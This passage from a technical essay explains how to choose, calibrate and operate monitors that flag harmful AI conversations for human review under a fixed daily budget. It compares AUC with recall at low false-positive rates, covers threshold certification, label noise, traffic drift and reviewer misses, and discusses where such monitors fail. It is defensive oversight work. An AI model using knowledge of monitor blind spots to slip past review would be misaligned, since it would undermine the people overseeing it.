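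F1 also depends heavily on the base rate. The blog post *CoT monitorability* describes a hypothetical monitor used on several models, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate on each. Its formula gives an F1 of 0.99 for a model that misbehaves half the time and 0.66 for one that misbehaves 1% of the time. For a model that misbehaves 1 time in 10,000, F1 would be 0.02. A monitor that flags everything gets an F1 of 0.67 on a balanced test set.

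For this reason, some researchers who study whether monitors can detect misbehaviour from a model's written reasoning have switched to the square of the g-mean. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), following work by Guan and colleagues, defines it as recall times specificity, where specificity is the share of benign items that the monitor leaves alone:

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = R\,(1 - F)$$

The metric doesn't depend on the base rate, and monitors that flag everything or nothing score zero. That makes sense for measuring how transparent a model's reasoning is, since a model shouldn't look opaque just because it rarely misbehaves.

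It is a bad guide to a small review budget, because specificity hardly changes at low false-positive rates. Raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the reviews by about ten but lowers specificity only from 99.9% to 99%. B's score is highest at a false-positive rate of about 9%, which means about 90,000 reviews a day, and A's is highest at 16%.

*CoT monitorability* gives the example of a monitor with 64% recall and no false positives, which has the same g-mean as one with 80% recall and 80% specificity. The post's concern is the 36% of misbehaviour that the first monitor misses. But a team with a budget of 1,000 reviews would much prefer the first monitor, because the second would produce 200,000 false alarms at its threshold.

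### How privacy researchers changed their metric

Privacy researchers have already had this argument about membership-inference attacks, in which someone tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The attacker scores each example and guesses "member" above a threshold, much as a monitor flags an item. Until 2021, researchers mostly evaluated these attacks by accuracy or AUC.

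*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) argues that averages like these miss important differences between attacks. It compares a hypothetical attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else with one that is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to anyone's privacy.

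Real attacks had the opposite fault. The simplest one labels an example as training data if the model's error on it is low. On an image classifier, it was about 60% accurate when half the examples were members of the training set, but that accuracy came from recognising non-members. It was no better than chance at any false-positive rate below 20%, and at 0.1% it identified no members.

Carlini's group recommended reporting recall at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. They chose this over precision and recall because the share of members in the population is often unknown. The new metric reordered the existing attacks:

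| Attack on the CIFAR-10 image classifier | Accuracy | Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Yeom and colleagues (the simple attack) | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 56.3% | 1.7% |
| Long and colleagues | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA, the attack that Carlini's group developed | 63.8% | 8.4% |

They also recommended plotting the whole ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that the step from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as the step from 10% to 100%. On these axes, monitor B's curve would be far above A's at the left, whereas on ordinary axes the two curves look similar and cross.

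*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) describes the metric as widely adopted. The choice of metric still affects which attack looks best. *Learning-Based Difficulty Calibration for Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) presents an attack with a higher AUC than LiRA, but LiRA has higher recall at low false-positive rates when the attacker can train more than 32 auxiliary models.

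Jälkö and colleagues show that using one threshold for everyone produces different false-positive rates for different people's data, even if the overall rate is on target. The same could happen with a monitor. Its overall false-positive rate might be 0.1% while the rate for security researchers, whose ordinary work looks suspicious, is much higher.

Recall at a low false-positive rate is the right thing to measure, but it is easy to measure badly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel et al., 2026) found that earlier tests had overstated LiRA's performance by setting thresholds on the target model's own data and by making half the examples members of the training set. When thresholds came from the attacker's own models and at most 10% of examples were members, the near-perfect precision often dropped substantially. The examples flagged at very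 low false-positive rates also changed a lot between training runs, although the overall rankings were more stable.

The comparison with privacy is limited because a monitor needs decent recall as well as a low false-positive rate. An attacker who exposes only 0.1% of people has still done real damage, but a monitor that finds only 0.1% of misuse is close to useless.

### When the budget varies

A team that doesn't know its exact budget usually still knows a range. It can then average recall over that range:

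$$\text{mean recall} = \sum_j w_j\, R(K_j)$$

where *w*ⱼ is the share of days on which the team expects to have *K*ⱼ reviews. Suppose the team has 1,000 reviews on each of five weekdays and 300 on each weekend day. It would find about 12 harmful conversations a day with A and 46 with B. If all the team knows is that its false-positive rate will be somewhere between 0.05% and 0.2%, equal weights give a mean recall of about 15% for A and 49% for B.

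The team should choose the weights before looking at the results, since otherwise it can pick a range that favours the monitor it already likes. It should also plot each monitor's recall over the whole range. If the curves cross, one monitor is better on quiet days and the other on busy days, so the team has a choice to make that the average doesn't show.

Baranovski similarly suggests fixing a policy for acting on scores and measuring its Youden index, or doing this for several plausible policies if the right one is uncertain. At tiny false-positive rates, this index is nearly equal to recall. Baranovski also defines a version of AUC that counts only pairs in which the policy acts on one item and not the other, but warns against ranking models by it. In one example, a lending model that approves one good borrower and no bad ones scores higher on this version than a model that approves three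 good borrowers and one bad one.

### When some harms are worse

All the metrics so far treat every harmful item alike, but a missed attempt to build a weapon is much worse than a missed spam campaign. A team can give each harmful item a severity *s*ᵢ and measure the share of total severity that it finds:

$$\text{severity-weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_{\text{flagged harmful items}} s_i}{\sum_{\text{all harmful items}} s_i}$$

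Suppose that 95 of the 100 harmful conversations are minor and 5 are serious, and that a serious one counts as much as 100 minor ones. If the 48 conversations B caught were all minor, while the 14 A caught included 4 serious ones, A would be the better monitor, with a severity-weighted recall of 69% compared with B's 8%.

The weight of 100 is arbitrary, but it may not need to be precise. In this example, A is better whenever a serious conversation counts for more than 9.5 minor ones, and people who can't agree on an exact weight may well agree that it is above 9.5. Reporting recall separately for minor and serious harm also lets readers apply their own weights, but the serious group will often be tiny, so its recall will be very uncertain.

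If severity matters, it should affect the order of the review queue as well as the metric. Suppose serious harm is weighted 100 times as heavily as minor harm. Reviewers should then see a conversation with a 5% chance of serious harm (5% × 100 = 5) before one with a 90% chance of minor harm (90% × 1 = 0.9). A monitor that ranks only by the probability of harm would put the second conversation first. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about medicine: if young patients gain more from cancer surgery, a 15% risk of progression may justify operating on a young patient but not on an old one.

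### Which metric to use

Flores and colleagues sort metrics by whether decisions share a quota and whether the threshold is known in advance. The choice of metric for a monitor also depends on whether the test data have a realistic base rate and whether some harms are much worse than others.

| Situation | Choose the monitor by | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of reviews; test data have a realistic base rate | Recall in the top *K* | Precision in the top *K* |
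| Fixed number of reviews; test data have extra harmful items | Recall where the ROC curve crosses the budget line | Precision projected to the live base rate |
| Unknown base rate, or flags that block automatically | Recall at a fixed false-positive rate | ROC curve with logarithmic axes |
| Budget known only as a range or a schedule | Mean recall over the stated budgets | Recall at each budget |
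| Number of reviewers still undecided | Net benefit at several budgets | Chance that one more review finds harm |
| Some harms much worse than others | Severity-weighted recall at the budget | Recall for each level of severity |
| First stage of a cascade | Recall of the whole cascade at the human budget | The first stage's recall at the rate the next stage can handle |
| Research with no particular use in view | AUC | Recall at several low false-positive rates |

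## Estimating recall at a small budget from limited test data

A team wants to compare monitors by their recall at its review budget, but a small test can measure that recall badly. In a test set with 1,000 benign conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.1% is a single conversation, so one unusual score can move the threshold a long way. The best argument for AUC is that it uses all 1,000 benign scores, which makes it steadier, so it may lead to better choices even though it only roughly measures what the team wants to compare.

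### The case for AUC

Rosset (2004), in *Model Selection via the AUC*, made this argument about error rates. Rosset showed that choosing a classifier by its AUC on test data may lead to fewer future mistakes than choosing the one with the fewest mistakes on that data. Using AUC adds approximation error, because it measures something other than the goal, but it can reduce estimation error, which comes from having too little data. Rosset looked at the overall error rate, not at recall at an extreme threshold. Such recall is noisier than the error rate, which strengthens the case for AUC, but AUC is also a worse approximation to it.

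*An Empirical Evaluation of Ranking Measures With Respect to Robustness to Noise* (Berrar, 2014) compares AUC with several other measures, including the H-measure and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic (the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate at any threshold). Berrar trained a classifier on each of ten real data sets, then made a worse copy by replacing a tenth of its scores with random numbers. When 10% of the labels were reassigned at random, AUC rated the worse copy higher 4.3% of the time on average, compared with 5.1% for the H-measure and 5.4% for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Berrar calls AUC "arguably the most robust" of the established measures, although most differences were small, and the other two did slightly better when the labels in simulated data were wrong.

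This supports AUC less than it seems to. Berrar didn't test recall at a fixed false-positive rate or partial AUC. Replacing scores at random also pulls the whole ROC curve towards the diagonal, so the worse copy tends to be worse at every threshold. The experiment shows that AUC works well despite noise when the curves don't cross. *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) found that AUC ranked six models more consistently than other measures across 156 data sets. However, those data sets differed in base rate, which is a separate problem from small samples.

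*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* makes the strongest formal case for comparing whole AUCs. The case applies when both ROC curves come from the same single-parameter family, such as one where the odds ratio between harmful and benign flags is the same at every threshold. AUC and partial AUC then always rank the two monitors in the same order, and comparing whole AUCs is more likely to detect a real difference. The paper recommends testing whether the curves depart from this shape, and comparing whole AUCs if they don't appear to.

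For example, suppose a team improves monitor A so that its harmful scores average 2.3 instead of 2, with the same spread. The new version is better at every threshold. If the team tests each version on a separate set of 100 harmful and 1,000 benign conversations, the better version would have the higher AUC about 94% of the time. It would have the higher recall only about three-quarters of the time if the team sets each threshold at the highest benign score in the test. AUC can therefore be the better guide for comparing successive versions of one monitor. But a small test may fail to detect that two curves have different shapes, especially at the left end, where the test has few benign items.

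### Monitors A and B in a small test

Monitors A and B have curves of different shapes. Testing either one on 100 harmful and 1,000 benign conversations gives 100,000 pairs, but these are far from 100,000 independent observations, because each harmful conversation appears in 1,000 of them. The standard error of AUC, which is the typical size of its random error, is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{V_h}{H} + \frac{V_b}{m}}$$

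for *H* harmful and *m* benign items. Here *V*ₕ is how much harmful items vary in the share of benign items they outscore, and *V*_b is how much benign items vary in the share of harmful items that outscore them, both measured as variances. For A both are about 0.017, and for B they are 0.041 and 0.006. The harmful items therefore cause most of the error in AUC, as they do for recall with a known threshold, whose standard error is √(*R*(1 − *R*)/*H*).

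| Measure | A | B | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.921 ± 0.014 | 0.910 ± 0.021 | 0.011 | 0.025 |
| Recall at a 0.1% false-positive rate, threshold known | 14% ± 3 | 48% ± 5 | 34 points | 6 points |
| Recall, threshold set at the highest benign test score | 12% ± 7 | 45% ± 8 | 33 points | 11 points |

(The numbers after ± are standard errors, and the last column assumes that the team tests each monitor on different items.)

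A test on this data would distinguish A from B more reliably by recall than by AUC. AUC has the smaller errors, but the gap in recall is larger relative to its error. The gap in AUC is less than half its standard error, so A would score higher about two times in three. The gap in recall is about three times its standard error, even with the extra error from setting the threshold, so B would score higher more than 99% of the time.

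Collecting more data doesn't make AUC a better way to choose here. With ten times as many items of each kind, choosing by AUC would select A, the wrong monitor, more than nine times in ten. In Rosset's terms, more data reduces the estimation error but not the approximation error.

Real comparisons can look like this too. On high-stakes messages, Gao found an AUC of 0.940 for the text monitor and 0.957 for its combination with a probe, but at the 5% budget the combination's recall was 26 points higher (95% interval 15 to 43 points). *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* compares radiologists with software for reading mammograms. The difference in AUC was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.21), but the difference in a partial area was (*p* = 0.03). That area covered only thresholds with at least 90% recall, at the opposite end of the curve from a small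 review budget, but the result shows that using less of the curve doesn't always reduce statistical power.

### Testing both monitors on the same items

A team should test both monitors on the same conversations. If one attack is unusually easy, it raises both scores and mostly cancels out of the difference. Writing SE for standard error and ρ for the correlation between the two estimates, the standard error of the gap becomes

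$$\sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_A\text{SE}_B}$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error of the gap in AUC between A and B falls from 0.025 to 0.013, which is still larger than the gap.

This is why *pROC* warns against judging AUC differences by eye. A small difference can be significant when the curves are strongly correlated, and a larger one can be insignificant in a small sample. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUCs of 0.80 and 0.82 requires from 909 to 3,709 items of each class. For continuous scores, strong correlation between the two tests reduces the number required by 68% compared with weak correlation.

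When two monitors are tested on the same items, the difference in their recall depends only on the harmful items that one catches and the other misses. If the monitors were equally good, each would catch about half of these items, and McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the observed one would then be. *Case-Level Verification in Scanner-LLM Cascades* (2026) used it to compare two ways of having a language model check a scanner's alerts. The methods disagreed on 20 items, and the new one was right on 13 of them. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 26% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of an improvement.

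The split would be much clearer for A and B. If their catches were independent, B would catch about 41 harmful conversations that A missed, and A would catch about 7 that B missed. With fixed thresholds, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in a million tests.

A test with 100 harmful items measures recall only roughly. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) calculates that the estimate is accurate to within about 10 percentage points when true recall is 50%. Higher recall takes fewer items to estimate. For a 90% interval of plus or minus 5 points, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) recommends 170 harmful items if recall is about 80% and 99 if it is about 90%. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), one monitor has a measured recall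 of 42%, with a 95% interval from 34% to 51%. A test of that size could not distinguish monitors whose recalls differ by two or three points.

### How many benign items a threshold needs

Benign items matter for a different reason, which is that they determine whether the threshold really keeps within the budget. Suppose a team wants to be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is at most α. It can work out the smallest possible test as follows:

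1. Call *t*\* the score that exactly a share α of benign traffic exceeds. A threshold below *t*\* breaks the budget.
2. The strictest threshold that the test data can supply is the highest score among its *m* benign items. This is below *t*\* only if all *m* scores are below *t*\*.
3. Each score is below *t*\* with probability 1 − α. If the items are independent, all of them are below it with probability (1 − α)ᵐ.
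4. This probability must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

| False-positive rate to certify | Benign items needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) give this bound in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* and simulate what happens when people ignore it. They generated 1,000 data sets and in each one chose the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5% of the benign items. About half of these thresholds had a true false-positive rate above 5%.

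The same arithmetic gives the lowest false-alarm rate that a given test can certify. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) calculates that 150 normal items are enough to certify a rate of 2% but not 1%. Even a threshold set at the highest score among those items gives only 78% confidence that the true rate is at most 1%.

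A measured false-positive rate of 0.1% is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. If a monitor flags one of 1,000 benign items, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 0.47%, which would mean 4,700 reviews a day in the running example. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) points out that, for intrusion detectors, one divided by the number of benign items is the smallest possible change in the measured rate, not a confidence limit.

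Using only the minimum number of benign items also lowers recall. With exactly 2,995, the team has to set the threshold at the highest score among them, which is usually stricter than necessary. More items allow a lower threshold with the same confidence.

| Benign items | Threshold that certifies 0.1% | Typical true false-positive rate | Recall of A | Recall of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | Highest benign score | 0.02% | 7% | 40% |
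| 10,000 | 5th highest | 0.05% | 10% | 44% |
| 100,000 | About the 84th highest | 0.08% | 13% | 47% |
| Unlimited | Exact | 0.1% | 14% | 48% |

*When accuracy hides risk* (2026) reports a larger loss in a test on surgical video. A certified threshold, set partly with 135 videos on which experts disagreed, had 13% recall. The best threshold in hindsight would have reached 24% within the same limit. The safety margin was one of several causes of this gap. With another scoring model in the same study, the certified threshold lost no recall.

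Certifying a threshold doesn't measure recall, because the calculation uses no harmful items. A monitor that gives random scores can pass with 59 benign items at a 5% budget, yet it will catch at most about 5% of the harm. More benign items can't fix a monitor whose harmful and benign scores overlap at the top. Gao therefore treats having enough data to certify a threshold as a separate requirement from catching enough harm at it.

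Benign items are usually easy to get. When only 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of live traffic is almost entirely benign, so the team can use it to set B's threshold without labeling it. A sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 10 harmful ones. About 5 of those would score above B's threshold, along with about 100 benign ones, so the harmful conversations would hardly affect where the threshold goes. With a sample this large, the error in the recall estimate comes almost entirely from having few harmful examples.

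### Too many items with the top score

A large sample doesn't help if so many benign items share the top score that no threshold fits the budget, as happened with one of the monitors Pramod and colleagues built. There are several ways to fix this.

The team can get finer scores by asking the model for a score out of 100 instead of 10, or by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The wider scale may add little, since a model can still produce mostly round numbers, and not every provider reveals the probabilities. Finer scores also make statistical tests more powerful. Emir and colleagues calculate that comparing two AUCs takes 24% to 53% fewer items with continuous scores than with discrete ones.

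*Several scores for each item.* Suppose a monitor gives each of 4% of benign conversations a 10 half the time, and gives harmful ones a 10 nine times out of ten. On the million conversations, 20,000 benign and 90 harmful ones would tie at 10, and a random 1,000 of these would include four or five harmful ones. If the monitor scored each conversation six times, only about 625 benign and 53 harmful ones would get a 10 every time. The reviewers could read them all with over 300 reviews left. Rescoring only the conversations that got a 10 the first time would add about 100,000 calls to the monitor, compared with five million for rescoring everything. Rescoring doesn't help if the monitor gives the same benign conversations a 10 every time.

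*Breaking ties at random* takes no extra work, but recall can be very low, as with the four or five finds out of 100, and whether reviewers see a particular conversation depends on luck. In a test, the team should report the average recall over many random orders, which is the height of the slanted line on the ROC curve. It should not let software break ties by file order. If the harmful examples come first in the file, they will rank above every harmless example with the same score, and recall will look far too high.

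Gao flags an item only if its score is strictly above the certified threshold, so tied scores can make the true false-positive rate lower than the bound but never higher.

### Wrong labels and repeated items

A few wrong labels can distort an estimate at the left end of the curve. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 test conversations labelled benign are actually harmful, and that they score like other harmful conversations. This lowers AUC by less than 0.001. But a 0.1% false-positive rate allows only ten flags among the conversations labelled benign, and with monitor B, about eight of those would be mislabelled harmful conversations. To stay within the apparent budget, the team would raise B's threshold until its true false-positive rate was 0.02%. B's measured recall would then fall from 48% to 40%, while A's would fall from 14% to 12%. The better monitor loses more because it ranks more of the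 mislabelled conversations near the top.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, with scores distributed like monitor A's. If 15% of the items labelled benign are really harmful, a threshold of 2.52 appears to have a false-positive rate of 5%. The true rate is 0.6%, and recall is 30% instead of the 64% that a true 5% rate would give. The paper's method corrects for this, but it needs a safe minimum estimate of how many labels are wrong. With ordinary estimates, even unbiased ones, the true rate could exceed the limit too often. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) reports that with more than two classes, ignoring wrong labels can make a threshold either too strict or too loose.

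A simpler remedy is to reread the highest-scoring "benign" items, since only those affect the threshold. The team should do this for every candidate monitor, because correcting labels for only one monitor would give it an unfair advantage. At six minutes per item, reading the top 50 for each of two monitors takes ten hours.

Repeated items cause a different error, because the formula for *m* assumes that items are independent. If 2,995 benign conversations are 300 requests that each appear about ten times, they support a claim of about 1%, not 0.1%. The team can remove near-copies, or count users or tasks instead of conversations.

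The bootstrap, a common method for computing intervals for recall, draws many random samples from the test items and measures how much recall varies across them. If several items come from one source, the team should draw whole sources rather than individual items. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) resamples whole questions because treating related reasoning traces as independent would make the intervals too narrow.

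### Extending the curve beyond the data

A team with only 1,000 benign items could fit a smooth curve to the measurable part of the ROC curve and extend it to a false-positive rate of 0.1%. One recent approach, from Redwood Research and cited by Gao, assumes that the log-odds of recall are a linear function of the log-odds of the false-positive rate. A line through B's true values at 5% and 1% predicts 44% recall at 0.1%, close to the true 48%. For A, the same method predicts 11%, and the true value is 14%.

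This works because the scores of A and B follow a normal distribution even in the tails. Suppose instead that 0.5% of benign traffic comes from security researchers, and that their conversations have an average score of 3 instead of 0. A sample of 1,000 would include about five of them, which is easy to overlook. A threshold of 3.09, chosen by fitting a normal distribution to the rest, would flag about 0.33% of benign traffic and produce 3,300 reviews a day instead of 1,000. If the threshold were raised to flag only 0.1% of benign traffic, recall would be about 33% for B and 3% for A.

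A team can therefore use a fitted curve to help decide which monitors to test on a larger scale, but not to show that a threshold fits the budget. Gao avoids extrapolation.

### Screening by area and deciding by recall

Because AUC varies little between test samples, a team can use it for a first comparison without basing the final choice on it. The team can test all its candidates on one small shared set and compare their AUCs and their partial AUCs up to, say, a 5% false-positive rate. With 1,000 benign items, that range covers 50 benign scores instead of one. Mean recall over that range is 48% for A and 68% for B, a gap of about three standard errors, so even a small test would usually rank B first.

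This step is meant to drop monitors that are clearly worse, not to find the best one. A reasonable rule is to drop a monitor if its partial AUC is below the highest one by more than two standard errors of the difference. Dropping monitors for a low AUC alone is riskier, because it could eliminate one like the perplexity detector, which did well only at the left end of the curve.

The surviving monitors then need a larger test. The team sets each one's threshold on a large, deduplicated sample of recent traffic and measures recall on harmful items that it didn't use for screening. It needs new items because the monitor that scores best in a noisy comparison tends to score above its true recall. If ten monitors all had a true recall of 48%, with independent standard errors of 5 points, the best would score about 56% on average.

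The team should report each monitor's recall at the budget with an interval, and the gap in recall between each pair of monitors with its own interval. Dugas and Gadoury (2010) warn that intervals for ROC curves can contain the true value much less often than they should. The usual interval formula for recall fails when a monitor catches nothing, because it gives a zero-width interval. An exact binomial interval for 0 catches out of 38 extends from 0% to about 9%.

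If the interval for the gap includes zero, the team can collect more harmful examples or choose the monitor that costs less to run. If the two monitors are versions of the same design and their curves have similar shapes, AUC is a sensible way to break the tie.

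## Setting the threshold and running the queue

Once a team has chosen a monitor, it has to turn the scores into a daily queue and keep the queue working as traffic changes, and AUC doesn't help with either task.

### From recent traffic to a threshold

The team in the running example could set up monitor B like this:

1. Take the scores of all conversations from a recent period, counted in the units that reviewers open. A full week covers the difference between weekdays and weekends. As in testing, nobody needs to label these conversations.
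2. Choose the threshold that the right share of them exceeds. For 1,000 reviews a day this is the top 0.1%, or slightly less if the queue is live and needs room for busy days. That room is cheap: aiming for 900 flags instead of 1,000 costs B less than one find a day.
3. Lock the threshold, and record it with the version of the monitor and the dates of the traffic. Only then measure recall on harmful test items. Adjusting the threshold after seeing the results would make the monitor look better than it is.
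4. Compare the number of flags each day with the number expected.
5. Set a new threshold on newer traffic if the numbers drift apart, or if anyone changes the monitor or the model it watches.

A monitor's false-positive rate in use depends heavily on the traffic used to set its threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied them to prompts from real chatbot users. The jailbreak detector MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the real users' benign prompts, depending on the model. With only 200 prompts, chance alone could have raised the rate to about 9%, but not this high. Equally small samples of real users' prompts gave thresholds with fewer false alarms, so the problem was the kind of prompt, not the number. Thresholds set on one collection of real prompts also transferred more reliably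 to another collection, though not exactly.

Setting the threshold on curated prompts also made recall look too high. On Llama 2, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on average with a threshold set on Dolly prompts, but 57.0% with one set on real users' prompts. A team that raises its threshold to get back within its review budget should therefore measure recall again.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), which tests guardrails based on text similarity, reports an even larger failure. During calibration, its thresholds flagged none of 192 benign replies from either of two models. If those replies were independent, the true false-alarm rates should have been below about 1.5%. After the request templates and source formats changed, the thresholds flagged 7.8% of benign replies from one model and 35.9% from the other. Gao's thresholds on AgentDojo failed in the same way, giving up to 20%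 false alarms when they were meant to give at most 10%.

### A fixed threshold or a daily top 1,000

A fixed threshold keeps the standard for review constant but lets the workload vary. Reviewing the top 1,000 each day does the opposite. Suppose a new feature attracts users whose harmless conversations look slightly more suspicious, which raises all of B's benign scores by 0.3 standard deviations. The table compares this with an ordinary day and with a day when benign scores fall by the same amount.

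| | Flags at the fixed threshold | Finds, if reviewers read flags as they arrive | Finds in the daily top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 1,000 | 48 | 48 |
| Benign scores rise | 2,560 | 19 | 42 |
| Benign scores fall | 380 | 48 | 54 |

When benign scores rise, the fixed threshold flags over two and a half times as many items as the team can read. Reviewers could recover most of the finds they would otherwise lose by starting with the highest scores, but they would then in effect be reading the top 1,000. When benign scores fall, the threshold flags too few items, and about 620 reviews go unused.

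Reviewing the top 1,000 conversations finds at least as much on all three days, but the cut-off score changes without anyone noticing because the workload looks normal. On the bad day, the cut-off rises from about 3.1 to 3.4, so reviewers skip a conversation scoring 3.2 that they would ordinarily have read. The team should therefore record each day's cut-off and investigate when it changes.

Hospitals have experienced this kind of overflow. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao et al., 2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model at a fixed threshold in early 2020. From three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses reported getting too many. The study didn't measure the alerts' accuracy,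 and many of the extra ones may have been correct, because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the remaining patients were sicker.

An AI team could face the same ambiguity. Raising the threshold automatically whenever the queue overflows can hide a real surge in misuse. Reviewers should first read a random sample of the extra flags. The team can raise the threshold if nearly all are benign, but it needs more reviewers if many are harmful.

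In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) model a bank's alerts as the *k* riskiest transactions of the day. They acknowledge that this is a simplification, since real systems raise alerts while transactions are still coming in. A team with a live queue can approximate this by resetting the threshold every day from the past week's scores and reviewing the highest scores first. The team can also commit to always reading everything above a second, much higher threshold. With monitor B, only about 63 conversations a day score above 4, and about half of them are harmful. Even on the bad day there would be about 140.

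### How much the monitor misses

The daily number of flags is a good check on workload but a very poor one on recall. Only 48 of B's 1,000 flags are harmful. If B suddenly missed all the harm, the total would drop to 952, which could easily happen by chance. Reviewers would notice that they were finding nothing harmful, but they couldn't tell whether the monitor had failed or the misuse had stopped.

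To find out, the team can review a random sample of conversations below the threshold. Each harmful conversation in the sample stands for many others that nobody read, so the team weights it by one over its chance of being sampled, πᵢ:

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_{\text{harmful items in the sample}} \frac{1}{\pi_i}$$

If the team reads 1 in 20,000 conversations below the threshold, each harmful one it finds represents an estimated 20,000 misses. The team can then estimate recall by dividing the number of harmful conversations found in the main queue by that number plus the estimated misses.

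Missed cases are hard to find by random review because they are so rare. Monitor B misses 52 harmful conversations a day among the 999,000 below the threshold, so finding one takes about 19,000 random reviews, or 19 days' work for the whole team. If the team set aside 50 reviews a day for random checks, it would find a missed case about once a year. The team would otherwise use those 50 reviews at the bottom of the main queue, where about 1 conversation in 160 is harmful. It would therefore give up finding one harmful conversation there roughly every three days, or about 120 for every missed case it discovered.

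A small sample also gives a very unreliable estimate of how many harmful conversations the monitor misses. A random 1,000 conversations would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time, which would show only that the monitor probably misses fewer than about 3,000 a day. Finding one would suggest that it misses about 1,000 a day, when it actually misses 52. The sample can still help reveal a very large mistake. If a new kind of misuse produced 5,000 low-scoring conversations a day, 1,000 random reviews would include about five of them.

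Sampling more heavily just below the threshold finds missed cases much faster, because about 1 in 1,000 conversations scoring between 2 and 3.1 is harmful. These near misses are useful for retraining the monitor, but they improve the estimate of total misses only slightly, because 31 of the 52 missed conversations score below 2, among about 977,000 benign ones. Even the best division of reviews between the two score ranges would reduce the number needed for a given accuracy by only about a quarter. It is more practical to have a stronger language model read a large random sample and pass anything suspicious to human reviewers. This gives a minimum estimate of total misses, because the stronger model will miss some cases too.

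Dal Pozzolo and colleagues consider random checks unrealistic even for card fraud. They expect investigators to ignore requests to check transactions that are probably genuine, and each of these checks would take the place of one on a riskier transaction. However, *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) does include active learning in a system with a fixed number of daily alerts. Active learning chooses items to label partly for what the classifier can learn from them.

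Banks have less need for random checks because cardholders report many of the frauds that investigators miss. AI companies can't rely on this. Someone who gets help with a cyberattack won't report it, and the victim may never know that an AI system was involved. Reviewing a small random sample is therefore worthwhile for an AI team, as long as nobody treats the result as a precise measurement of recall.

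### How much the reviewers miss

A harmful conversation can reach a reviewer and still go unrecognised. Recall after review is therefore a product:

$$\text{final recall} = \text{monitor's recall} \times \text{share of flagged harmful items that reviewers recognise}$$

If reviewers recognise 80% of the harmful conversations they read, monitor B's 48% becomes 38%.

Reviewers may do worse when harm is rare in the queue. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual searches, such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of images containing targets fell from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search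 performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images.

The queues in the running example are well within this range. About 1 in 21 conversations is harmful in B's queue, and about 1 in 73 in A's. A monitor that performs better at the team's budget may therefore show reviewers more harmful conversations and also make reviewers more likely to recognise them.

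Rare kinds of target can be hard to spot even when targets in general are not so rare. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied this using millions of searches from a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Reviewers who see scams every day might likewise overlook a rare conversation about a biological weapon.

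The effect has several possible causes. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, notes that rarity usually reduces both false alarms and correct detections, which suggests that people demand more evidence before saying "yes" and stop searching sooner. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) mainly blame mind wandering, in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. Some misses are slips by people who have got used to pressing "no".

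The size of the effect may be quite different for AI monitoring. A reviewer who spends six minutes reading a conversation has more time to notice something than a person glancing at an X-ray, but has to judge intent as well as spot an object. A team should therefore measure its own reviewers by planting conversations known to be harmful. If it planted twenty a day, reviewers would find about one fewer real harmful conversation every eight days. After five working days, the team would know its reviewers' recognition rate to within about 8 percentage points.

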